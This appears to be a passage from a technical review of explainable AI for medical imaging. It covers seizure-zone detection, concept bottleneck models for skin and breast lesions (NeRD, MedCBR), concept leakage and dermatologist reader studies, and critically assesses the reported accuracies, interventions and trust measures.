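The epilepsy task is to help doctors find the seizure onset zone, the area of the brain where seizures begin, before surgery. A program splits each functional MRI recording into more than 110 components, of which only about five come from that zone. XAI-MeD measures four expert-chosen features of each component, such as its number of activity clusters and whether activity extends into the fluid-filled ventricles.

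| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Components left for expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | 46.1% | 48.9% | 10 |
| Earlier knowledge-based method | 75.0% | 79.5% | 43 |
| XAI-MeD | 84.6% | 89.7% | 18 |

XAI-MeD is best compared with the knowledge-based method, because Urooj and colleagues trained the image network to separate noise from brain activity, not to find the seizure zone. XAI-MeD more than halved the expert's work and found more of the zones. It then reached 87.5% accuracy on recordings from a second hospital without retraining, even though the image network's accuracy at recognising noise fell from 80% to 70%. Among the three systems, this is the only direct test on a second hospital's patients for a rare target outside the eye. The paper doesn't report how many patients that hospital contributed, so the uncertainty in the 87.5% figure is unknown.

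### What else XAI-MeD added

The lesion detectors need training images on which experts have marked individual lesions. Urooj and colleagues name this as a limitation, but it also affects how to interpret their results, because the lesion-based classifiers benefited from much more detailed annotation than the transformer, which learned only from grades. The paper doesn't identify the source of the annotated images. If they came from several hospitals, the lesion-based classifiers drew on more than one source even in the test with one training collection.

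A fair control would give the same annotations to an ordinary network, for example by training a transformer to mark lesions as well as predict grades. If it generalised equally well, the annotations would explain the gain. The seizure system also used additional data: to balance the classes, its developers generated artificial examples of the rare components from the four expert features. The effect of these examples needs to be tested separately.

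Model size is also a possible cause, since the full system has ten classifiers and the transformer baseline may have had only one. Testing ten transformers in the same kind of tree would show how much the tree itself contributes. Size seems less likely to be the main explanation because the lesion-based classifiers did well on their own, and they use XGBoost, which is far smaller than a transformer. However, the detector that supplies their input is also a deep network.

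*Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization*, a later paper on the same two tasks, introduces GenEval, which combines expert knowledge with large vision-language models such as MedGemma-4B, a medical model with about four billion parameters. If GenEval outperforms XAI-MeD, the cause could be even harder to identify, because the improvement could come from the larger model. Running MedGemma-4B on the same images with and without the expert knowledge would show what the knowledge adds.

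## Diagnosing skin and breast lesions through named findings

The lesion-based classifiers in XAI-MeD graded an eye from haemorrhages and exudates, findings that an ophthalmologist would also name. A concept bottleneck model makes this intermediate step compulsory. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into scores for a fixed list of concepts, and a second part, $f$, receives only those scores:

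$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

A doctor can therefore overwrite a wrong finding, and $f$ recalculates the diagnosis. Researchers call this a concept intervention. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* on knee X-rays with ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Their model's typical error in grading arthritis was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the 0.44 of a network without named findings. When a program replaced two of the predicted findings with radiologists' labels, the error fell to about 0.3.

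Accuracy depends on how $g$ and $f$ are trained. Joint training adjusts both together, while sequential training finishes $g$ first. Independent training fits $f$ to the true findings, so it is the most accurate of the three when a doctor corrects every finding, but slightly less accurate than the others when nobody corrects any. In a joint model that gave the findings too little weight, correcting them made the grades slightly less accurate.

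Skin and breast lesions suit this design because doctors already describe them in standard terms. *DermoGPT* (2026) points out that dermatology is organised around the visible form of a lesion. Radiologists describe breast images using BI-RADS, a system from the American College of Radiology. *Post-Hoc Explainability of BI-RADS Descriptors in a Multi-task Framework* (2023) lists its main ultrasound terms: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features (what the image shows behind the mass). Radiologists then assign a numbered category for how strongly they suspect cancer, and categories 4 and 5 lead to a biopsy.

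### A correction worked by hand

Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma from three findings: an atypical pigment network $n$ (an irregular mesh of brown lines), a blue-white veil $v$ (a hazy bluish area) and irregular streaks $s$ at the edge. With invented weights, its score is

$$-2 + 1.8n + 2.0v + 1.2s$$

and an S-shaped curve turns the score into a probability. The table follows two lesions:

| | $n$ | $v$ | $s$ | Probability of melanoma |
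|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless lesion, as predicted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 79% |
| After removing the veil | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 44% |
| Melanoma, as predicted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 71% |
| After removing the streaks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 46% |
| After also adding the veil | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

In the harmless lesion, the "veil" is a reflection from the lens. When a dermatologist sets the veil finding to 0, the diagnosis becomes correct. In the melanoma, the model wrongly marked streaks as present and missed a real veil, and the two errors cancel out. If a dermatologist corrects only the streaks, the diagnosis becomes wrong.

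### How NeRD builds a reasoning chain

A bottleneck model scores every finding on its list, which gives a doctor a lot to check. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, instead train a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to write a short chain of findings that ends in a diagnosis. NeRD stands for Neuro-Symbolic Rule Distillation. It builds the training chains as follows:

1. A method from *LogicCBMs* (2025) learns rules about pairs of findings, with a weight for each diagnosis. Each rule goes to the diagnosis for which it has the larger weight.
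2. For each training image, a program takes the rules for the correct diagnosis and keeps those that the expert-labelled findings satisfy.
3. It joins these rules with "and", splits them into clauses and deletes duplicates.
4. Where a clause contains "or", it keeps only the parts that are true of this lesion.
5. It drops any absent finding that another finding already rules out.
6. A template lists the present findings, then the relevant absent ones, then the diagnosis.

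For example, two invented melanoma rules could be "atypical network or irregular streaks" and "blue-white veil and no typical network". If a lesion has an atypical network and a veil but no streaks, the first rule reduces to "atypical network". The second gives "veil" and "no typical network", but the program drops "no typical network" as redundant because a network can't be both typical and atypical. The chain then contains two findings instead of the 28 in the dataset.

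The program doesn't always find the shortest chain. If both halves of an "or" are true, step 4 keeps both, although one would satisfy the rule.

The rules only help to write training examples. For a new image, the vision-language model (Qwen3-VL, with eight billion parameters) writes the chain itself, and no program checks it against the rules. The program also builds the training chains backwards, starting from the correct diagnosis and selecting findings that support it.

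### NeRD's results on two skin datasets

Derm7pt has seven groups of findings, and its 395 test images show melanomas and other lesions. Fitzpatrick17k has 32 yes-or-no findings, and its 644 test images show benign and malignant conditions. Yang and colleagues compare NeRD with an ordinary image network (InceptionV3), several bottleneck models and WISE, an earlier method that selects findings with decision trees. "Findings" in the table is the share of predicted findings that match the expert labels:

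| Method | Derm7pt accuracy | Derm7pt F1 | Derm7pt findings | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | Fitzpatrick17k F1 | Fitzpatrick17k findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 81.8% | 55.0% | – | 88.0% | 55.0% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 79.5% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 52.8% | 79.7% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 79.0% | 34.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 13.9% | 91.6% |
| Joint LogicCBM | 79.8% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 87.7% | 55.9% | 69.0% |
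| Sequential LogicCBM | 78.0% | 54.5% | 64.8% | 88.5% | 58.0% | 71.8% |
| WISE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 57.1% | 86.7% | 56.1% | 85.9% |
| NeRD | 80.8% | 60.0% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 61.7% | 94.1% |

NeRD classified four more images correctly than the next-best interpretable method on Derm7pt and one more on Fitzpatrick17k, so either lead could be chance. The F1 scores differ more. Together with the accuracies, they imply that NeRD recognised 57 melanomas in Derm7pt, compared with 44 for InceptionV3 and 22 for the sequential bottleneck. NeRD also raised 17 more false alarms than InceptionV3. Finding more melanomas may justify the extra false alarms because the cancer is deadly, but lowering InceptionV3's cut-off for melanoma might achieve the same result. Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

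The scores for findings need a baseline too. An average Fitzpatrick17k image has only three of the 32 findings, so a program that called every finding absent would score about 91%. On Derm7pt it would score exactly 75%, the same as the joint bottleneck. NeRD's scores also cover only the six or so findings that each chain mentions, and on Fitzpatrick17k about five of those six are stated to be absent. On Derm7pt, almost a quarter of the statements were wrong, and this figure is more informative because half the statements there are about findings that are present.

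### The blinded expert evaluation

Yang and colleagues also asked people with dermatology training to diagnose lesions from the written findings alone. Three evaluators worked on Derm7pt and two on Fitzpatrick17k, with eight cases each. Every case appeared in four versions, shuffled so that nobody knew which method had produced which text. A correct answer earned 2 points if confident and 1 if hesitant, a wrong answer lost the same amount, and "uncertain" scored 0.

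| Text | Derm7pt | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|
| NeRD | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| WISE | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| All findings | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| NeRD with one or two findings removed | 0.83 | 0.31 |

On Fitzpatrick17k, NeRD's lead over the full list is only two points in total across 16 answers. One evaluator changing one hesitant answer from wrong to right could produce that gap.

A more basic problem is that the cases came from the training set. Their texts used expert-labelled findings, which NeRD's program had selected because they supported the correct diagnosis. Evaluators who read only supporting evidence should do well. The study therefore shows that the selected findings indicate the correct diagnosis when the program is given it in advance. It doesn't test the chains that the trained model generates for new patients, which could be just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. Reader studies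 with dermatologists, covered in the next section, test whether explanations help people diagnose actual images.

### Correcting NeRD's findings

For the intervention study, Yang and colleagues took the Derm7pt test images for which a model had given a wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong finding. They replaced the wrong findings with the expert labels. For NeRD, they then fed the corrected chain back into the model to get a new diagnosis.

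| | Sequential bottleneck | NeRD |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions corrected | 82 | 73 |
| Edits per lesion | 6.56 | 2.26 |
| Accuracy before | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy after | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| Diagnoses repaired | 16 | 20 |

The last row, which follows from the accuracies, shows that NeRD needed about eight edits per repaired diagnosis and the bottleneck about 34. Part of this difference may come from how edits are counted. Derm7pt's coding turns "typical", "atypical" and "absent" into separate yes-or-no entries, so correcting one confusion can take two edits in the bottleneck. The experimenters also corrected every error in the bottleneck, including ones that hardly affect the diagnosis. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) converts the step from findings to diagnosis into a small tree and uses it to choose the few findings most worth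 correcting. Comparing NeRD with a bottleneck guided in that way would be fairer.

The study also couldn't show whether correcting findings does harm, because it corrected them only in lesions that NeRD had misdiagnosed. A dermatologist wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and would also correct findings in some of the 319 lesions that NeRD had diagnosed correctly. If those corrections made 20 of the correct diagnoses wrong, about 6%, the gain would disappear. The melanoma in the worked example shows how this can happen.

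### Rules from data and rules from experts

NeRD has no OWL ontology or reasoner, although Yang and colleagues call its chains "ontology-grounded". It takes a list of findings from medical knowledge, along with the fact that some exclude each other. Its rules come from the training data, just as LearnAD, the Alzheimer's system, learned its rules from brain scans.

Learning rules can save experts months of writing them, and learned rules can't contain a slip like the missing question mark in the bone-disease ontology. But some pairs of findings will fit the training diagnoses by chance, because Derm7pt's 28 findings form 378 pairs, each of which can combine in several ways, and there are only 413 training images. NeRD also discards the weights once it has assigned a rule to a diagnosis, so a rule that barely favours melanoma counts as much in the chain as one that strongly favours it. An expert-written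 rule can also be wrong, but somebody can trace it to a guideline and dispute that guideline.

Yang and colleagues criticise WISE for choosing findings that separate the classes statistically, whether or not they matter clinically. But their own rules also come from a model trained to separate the same classes, and the evaluators never saw the rules. The most direct test would run an expert rule through the same pipeline. The seven-point checklist, a scoring rule that dermatologists developed for melanoma, could be used because Derm7pt's seven groups correspond to it.

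Experts can also contribute without writing complete rules. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, guided a model to prioritise the same findings as clinicians and let it learn the rest from data. This improved classification of white blood cells and skin lesions on datasets the model had not seen, including images prepared by different methods. These results are better evidence for reliability than NeRD's, which come from the same two datasets as its training images.

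### MedCBR: BI-RADS guidelines and breast images

MedCBR brings in expert knowledge as text. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, use guidelines at two points:

1. Before training, a vision-language model receives each image, its expert-labelled findings, the correct diagnosis and BI-RADS reporting guidance. It writes a short report that relates the findings to each other.
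2. An image network based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learns to match each image with its report. It also learns to predict the findings and the diagnosis.
3. For a new patient, a language model receives the predicted diagnosis, the predicted findings and a guideline on what each finding implies. It writes an explanation and suggests a BI-RADS category and a follow-up.

MedCBR's network predicts both the findings and the diagnosis from the same image features, so the diagnosis is not computed from the findings. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that editing a finding in such a model can't change the diagnosis. If a radiologist deletes "spiculated margin" (an edge with thin spikes), MedCBR may write a different explanation, but the predicted probability of cancer stays the same. The instructions for the language model begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct".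 MedCBR's text is therefore a post hoc explanation, like those of the chest X-ray systems.

Harmanani and colleagues tested MedCBR on BUS-BRA, a set of 1,875 breast ultrasound images from 1,064 patients, and on about 3,500 cropped mammography images from CBIS-DDSM. They added 256 ultrasound images from a third collection for training, and used photographs of 200 bird species to see whether the method works outside medicine. The medical columns give the area under the ROC curve:

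| Method | Ultrasound | Mammography | Birds (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original concept bottleneck | 84.8% | 79.6% | 62.9% |
| Bottleneck without expert labels | 60.0% | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| CLIP image network alone | 93.5% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| CLIP with a true bottleneck and guideline reports | 92.0% | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| MedCBR without guideline reports | 93.6% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| MedCBR | 94.2% | 84.0% | 86.1% |

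MedCBR easily beats the original bottleneck, but most of that lead comes from its stronger image network. It scores 0.7 points higher than CLIP alone on ultrasound and 1.6 points higher on mammography. The guideline reports account for 0.6 and 0.8 of those points, about as much as the results vary between runs. Those gains may not come from the guidelines, because the reports also describe the images in words. Training a version on reports written without the guideline would show how much the guideline itself adds.

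The comparison with radiologists is less favourable to MedCBR than the summary figures. On ultrasound, MedCBR correctly cleared 94.3% of benign lesions, against 75.8% for the radiologists, but it found only 82.5% of cancers, against their 93.9%, and so missed almost three times as many. A different cut-off would change the balance between cancers found and benign lesions cleared, and Harmanani and colleagues don't compare MedCBR with the radiologists at equal sensitivity.

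A radiologist also scored the explanations for 20 cases, without knowing the true diagnoses. MedCBR scored 95.4% for interpreting single ultrasound findings, 98.3% for combining them and 86.0% for assigning a BI-RADS category. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, scored higher, with 100%, 100% and 98%, but it found only 30% of the cancers and called every benign lesion malignant. Its explanations applied the guideline almost perfectly to findings that weren't in the image. A model can therefore score highly for reasoning while its diagnoses are useless. Harmanani and colleagues recognise this problem, describing such explanations as fluent but inconsistent with the visual evidence.

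The main practical limitation reported is the amount of expert labelling required. A trained radiologist marked 15 findings for the BUS-BRA lesions, or some 28,000 judgements if each image needed its own set. Performance can be poor without this work. The bottleneck model that uses no expert labels, and gets its list of findings from a language model, scored 60.0% on ultrasound, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

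### Hidden information in the findings

The most studied objection to bottleneck models is concept leakage, in which the score for a finding carries information about something else. For example, a network might give the blue-white veil a score of 0.9 in melanomas and 0.7 in harmless lesions that also have a veil. A dermatologist would read both scores as "veil present", but the second part of the model can use the difference to recognise melanoma. The explanation then omits the real reason for the diagnosis, and correcting either score to 1 erases the extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures this form of leakage separately from a second, in which the score for one finding carries information about another.

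*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows how much leakage can inflate accuracy. In one experiment, models had to recognise an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it. Two designs that pass on only the concepts themselves reached 24% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 99.9%, so most of its accuracy came from information that its concept scores were not supposed to contain. Almudévar and colleagues then added a training penalty for any information in a score beyond its concept. The strictest penalty removed all measurable leakage, and accuracy fell to 25%.

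A simpler defence is to round each finding's score to yes or no before using it for the diagnosis. This reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Even without leakage, the network may have learned the wrong meaning for a finding, a problem that a later section covers.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary, because no practical list of findings is complete. Its example, a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabelled units, reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model without leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. The classifier also improved when somebody corrected its concepts, provided that training had penalized wrong answers after a full correction. On this view, leakage is harmless if it stays in parts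 of the model that corrections don't change.

Espinosa Zarlenga later helped to show that this is not enough. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do unlimited damage even when his two conditions for harmless leakage hold almost exactly. They also trained bird classifiers with his penalty and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. This matters for diagnosis because doctors will usually correct only some of the findings, since few would check 50. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error reduced the share of such orders to 51%.

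The problem with that remedy is that a model can avoid harmful corrections by ignoring corrections altogether, as Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. When they applied the new penalty to bird classifiers with fixed starting predictions, only 8.5% of the harm from first corrections remained, but also only 9.3% of the benefit. They found a similar trade-off on three breast ultrasound collections when they trained models against the worst possible correction instead of the average one. This reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but reduced the benefit by more each time. On BUS-BRA, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073, in units of the training loss.

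Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the ultrasound results have limits. The 21 comparisons share images and models, and a separate test on 146 patients showed an effect in the same direction but was inconclusive. Their networks also predicted every group of BUS-BRA findings less accurately than a program that always chose the most common answer. Corrections might have a different effect if the predictions were better. An earlier system, in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024), did classify cancers better after its BI-RADS findings were corrected.

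### Whether the written chain produces the answer

A second objection to systems like NeRD is that the model may reach its diagnosis directly from the image and write a chain that merely sounds right. *S-Chain* (2025) found that medical models trained on written reasoning often named the anatomy but paid little attention to the marked image regions the reasoning was supposed to describe. Writing a chain doesn't reliably improve the answer either. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. They attribute this to weak perception, since an early misreading of the image can grow as the chain continues.

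In NeRD's intervention study, changing the chain corrected 20 of 73 wrong diagnoses, which suggests that the text has some influence. The other 53 stayed wrong even after the experimenters had corrected every wrong finding, so something other than the text also influences the diagnosis. Nor does the result show that the model used its own original chain, because it may defer to whatever text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) calls this deference the dominant confounder in medical settings. Useful controls would be to ask again with the chain unchanged and to insert false findings into the chains of correctly diagnosed lesions.

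A stronger reply is to change the design so that the answer has to come from the text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model describes the image and a separate classifier receives only the description. Adding one typical feature of the correct class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on frequently confused classes of non-medical images, though choosing the feature this way also gave the classifier a strong hint. Unlike NeRD's model, this classifier can't bypass the text, but the description could still leak hidden information through its choice of words.

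### Findings missing from the list

Even a perfectly faithful model can use only the findings on its list. How much this reduces performance depends on the task. The knee model lost no performance, because radiologists define the arthritis grade by the same findings that the model predicts. It matched an ordinary network while using about a quarter of the training data. In the MedCBR experiments, basing predictions only on the findings lowered performance by 2.2 points on ultrasound and 0.9 on mammography, and lowered accuracy on birds by 13.2 points.

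On Derm7pt, the sequential bottleneck still misdiagnosed 66 of the 82 lesions whose findings were corrected, even though all 28 findings then matched the expert labels. The list of findings may lack something that distinguishes those lesions. The part of the model that turns findings into a diagnosis may also cause errors, since it was trained on predicted findings rather than correct ones. Retraining that part on the expert labels would show how many of the 66 errors come from the list.

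The list of findings can be extended, but each addition requires more labels. It may take less work to label the most useful findings well. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), which draws on BI-RADS descriptions of 9,941 people from 20 datasets, identifies the margin of the lesion as the most influential descriptor. The alternative is to give the model a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis, as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that this connection may also carry information about a listed finding, so a radiologist who corrects the margin can't be sure that the original error no longer affects the diagnosis.

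## What dermatologists did with explanations in their own terms

Systems like NeRD and MedCBR name findings so that doctors can judge whether a diagnosis makes sense. Testing whether they can requires having doctors diagnose images with and without the explanations, which few studies have done. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, only eight of which examined how people interact with it. Since 2022, a group at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg has run two detailed experiments with explanations built from findings that dermatologists already use.

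### Eighteen criteria and one counting rule

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (moles) in dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). It uses ten criteria for melanoma, such as grey patterns, and eight for nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the diagnoses, labelled 3,611 images with these criteria. A network learned to predict the criteria, and a program diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria.

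Chanda and colleagues call their list an ontology, but it has no OWL classes, SWRL rules or reasoner. OWL could express the counting rule, but a reasoner could not derive "nevus" just because a second criterion is missing. The mild grade in the retinal example has the same limitation.

The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 81%. The same network trained without the criteria reached 80%, so using the experts' vocabulary did not reduce its accuracy.

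### Three rounds with the same lesions

In the reader study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, each diagnosed 15 images in three rounds. In the first round, they had no help and marked the criteria they saw. In the second, they also saw the system's diagnosis. In the third, they saw the diagnosis along with the criteria the system had detected, outlines of where the network had detected them, and a note on whether the evidence was strong. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and the clinicians were not told that the images were the same each time.

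| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 10 | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system, out of 10 | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Seeing the system's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding explanations raised it by only 0.9 points more, which was not significant (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 did not change. On average, the clinicians were still less accurate than the system.

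### Whether the machine and the clinicians saw the same things

Chanda and colleagues describe the system's explanations as strongly aligned with the clinicians'. They compared the criteria the system detected with those the clinicians had chosen in the first round, using the Dice score for lists instead of regions. If two lists contain two criteria each and share one, the score is 0.5. The average score was 0.27 between system and clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians.

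The system therefore agreed with a clinician about as well as another clinician did, but that is a low standard. Median agreement was close to zero in both comparisons, so about half the pairs of lists had almost nothing in common. A shared vocabulary evidently doesn't make experts describe a lesion in the same way. This also limits how well a doctor can check an explanation, because a colleague might have marked a finding that the doctor doesn't see.

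Agreement was better for melanomas (0.46 when the network and the dermatologist both diagnosed one) than for nevi (0.23). Much of the low agreement on nevi came from a single criterion, "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One dermatologist had labelled all 3,611 images and chose this criterion for most of the nevi. The training labels combined every annotator's choices, so the network learned this dermatologist's habit and made "melanoma simulator" its most common explanation for a nevus. Many participants disagreed with that explanation, which also gives them little to check because it names no visible structure that makes the lesion harmless.

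When clinician and system agreed on melanoma, the clinician's trust in the system was slightly higher if their criteria matched (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was −0.1.

### How much trust rose

The study's main result is that explanations increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both statistically significant increases. Averaged over all 1,714 readings, though, the published scores for both rose by only 3.5%, from 7.52 to 7.78 for confidence and from 6.72 to 6.95 for trust.

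The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which count increases more heavily than equal decreases. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average score stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

The scores also provide little evidence that the clinicians' trust was appropriate. In the third round, the system indicated whether its evidence was strong or weak, yet trust averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Trust depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they did not. Clinicians can also act differently from what they report. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

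### When the system was wrong

Chanda and colleagues don't report trust separately for right and wrong diagnoses, so it is unknown whether trust also rose when the system was wrong. The data are public, so other researchers could check this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has already reused them to study how to combine human and machine diagnoses.

The closest published measure is how often clinicians agreed with the system when it was wrong. They gave the same wrong diagnosis 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The 4.8-point rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.126; 95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). Each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses, so the study could not have measured this precisely.

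Dermatologists' agreement with the system seems to have risen less when its diagnosis was correct than when it was wrong. If the system was right on 81% of the images, the overall figures imply that agreement with correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%. Explanations that led to appropriate trust would raise agreement mainly where the system is right.

These estimates also show why the system's own accuracy matters. If it is right on a share $c$ of images, and explanations raise agreement by $a$ points when it is right and by $w$ points when it is wrong, the clinicians' accuracy changes by

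$$c\,a - (1-c)\,w$$

With $a = 1.8$ and $w = 4.8$, explanations from a system that is right 81% of the time raise clinicians' accuracy by about half a point. If the system is right less than 73% of the time, its explanations lower their accuracy. That threshold is very uncertain, but a benefit measured with a good system may disappear or reverse when the system performs poorly on a new hospital's images.

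### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a revised system and recorded where dermatologists looked. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first received only the system's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later diagnosed the same images with explanations. Most took part online while a webcam tracked their eyes, and 25 came in person and wore a dedicated eye tracker.

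| Group | Dermatologists | AI diagnosis | With explanation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| In person | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| All | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

This time the gain in balanced accuracy was significant, although 2.8 points on 16 images is less than half a lesion per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. A sign test, which is less sensitive because it counts only how many went up or down and ignores the size of each change, gives a P value of about 0.08 for that split. This suggests that the evidence is not overwhelming.

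Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain when the earlier one did not. The revised system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident finding instead of all of them, and the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence and trust. These changes may all have helped, but chance could also account for the difference between gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points. Judging from the P values, that difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

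### Practice or explanation?

Every dermatologist saw the plain diagnoses first and the explanations second. The apparent benefit of the explanations therefore includes any improvement from practice, greater familiarity with the system or a second look at each lesion.

Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. The studies they cite are about radiology, but the argument probably holds for skin lesions too. It solves only part of the problem, though, because people can improve at a task without remembering particular images. Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that dermatologists may have been more careful in one round than in the other.

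The usual solution is a crossover design, in which half the participants see the explanations first. If practice caused the gain, that half would do better in the second round, without explanations. Researchers could also measure the effect of practice directly with a third group that saw the plain diagnoses twice. The 2024 study used a fixed order too, so practice may have contributed to its six-point gain from plain AI.

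### What the eye movements add

The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. When the system gave only a diagnosis, dermatologists made 19.6 fixations per image if they disagreed with it and 14.2 if they agreed. When it also gave explanations, they made 22.7 and 16.7. Dermatologists examined disputed lesions for longer, but those lesions may have been harder to diagnose. The counts may have been higher with explanations only because there was extra text and outlines on the screen.

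For images that the system got wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists look more closely at the system's mistakes. In the 753 readings with usable eye-tracking data, agreement with the system rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Unlike the 2024 paper, this one doesn't report agreement with wrong diagnoses separately. The study also didn't measure trust.

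### A more accurate system without the rule

The revised system no longer uses the counting rule. Chanda and colleagues had found that the original network did not generalise well enough, because it could learn only from images in which experts had marked the criteria. They added a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images with a known diagnosis but no marked criteria. Balanced accuracy on the internal test set rose to 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for a plain network.

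The drawback is that, as in MedCBR, the findings no longer determine the diagnosis. No rule would stop the network from reporting a melanoma alongside criteria typical of a nevus. The 2025 result is therefore evidence about explanations in expert vocabulary and does not test a system that uses that vocabulary to reach its diagnosis.

The explainable system's advantage over a plain network also disappeared on images from a clinic that had not contributed to the training data. The explainable system scored 76.9% there and the plain network 77.1%. The dermatologists saw only images from the internal test set, where the system got about one diagnosis in seven wrong. At the other clinic it got almost one in four wrong, and the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped or misled the dermatologists there.

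### No trial of an ontology or SWRL system

No controlled study of medical imaging seems to have tested clinicians' use of an OWL ontology or SWRL rules. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used heat maps and similar methods. Six used named concepts, and a few displayed if-then rules or small decision trees. None of the 33 methods the review lists is an OWL ontology or a SWRL rule base.

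The malaria and retinal systems described earlier don't fill this gap either, so claims that doctors will trust such systems more, or use them better, rest on analogy with studies like those of Chanda and colleagues.

The analogy with a SWRL system is imperfect because such a system can also show the rule that fired, whereas the dermatologists saw only findings and their locations. Seeing the rule might help a doctor notice that a threshold doesn't suit the patient, or it might make a diagnosis based on a false finding more convincing.

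### Do explanations protect doctors from a faulty model?

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, hospital clinicians used chest X-rays and other records to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They also saw AI predictions, some of which came from deliberately biased models, and half the clinicians saw heat maps as well. In total, 457 clinicians completed at least one case.

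The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A normal model raised it by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps appeared to reduce the biased model's harm by about two points, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

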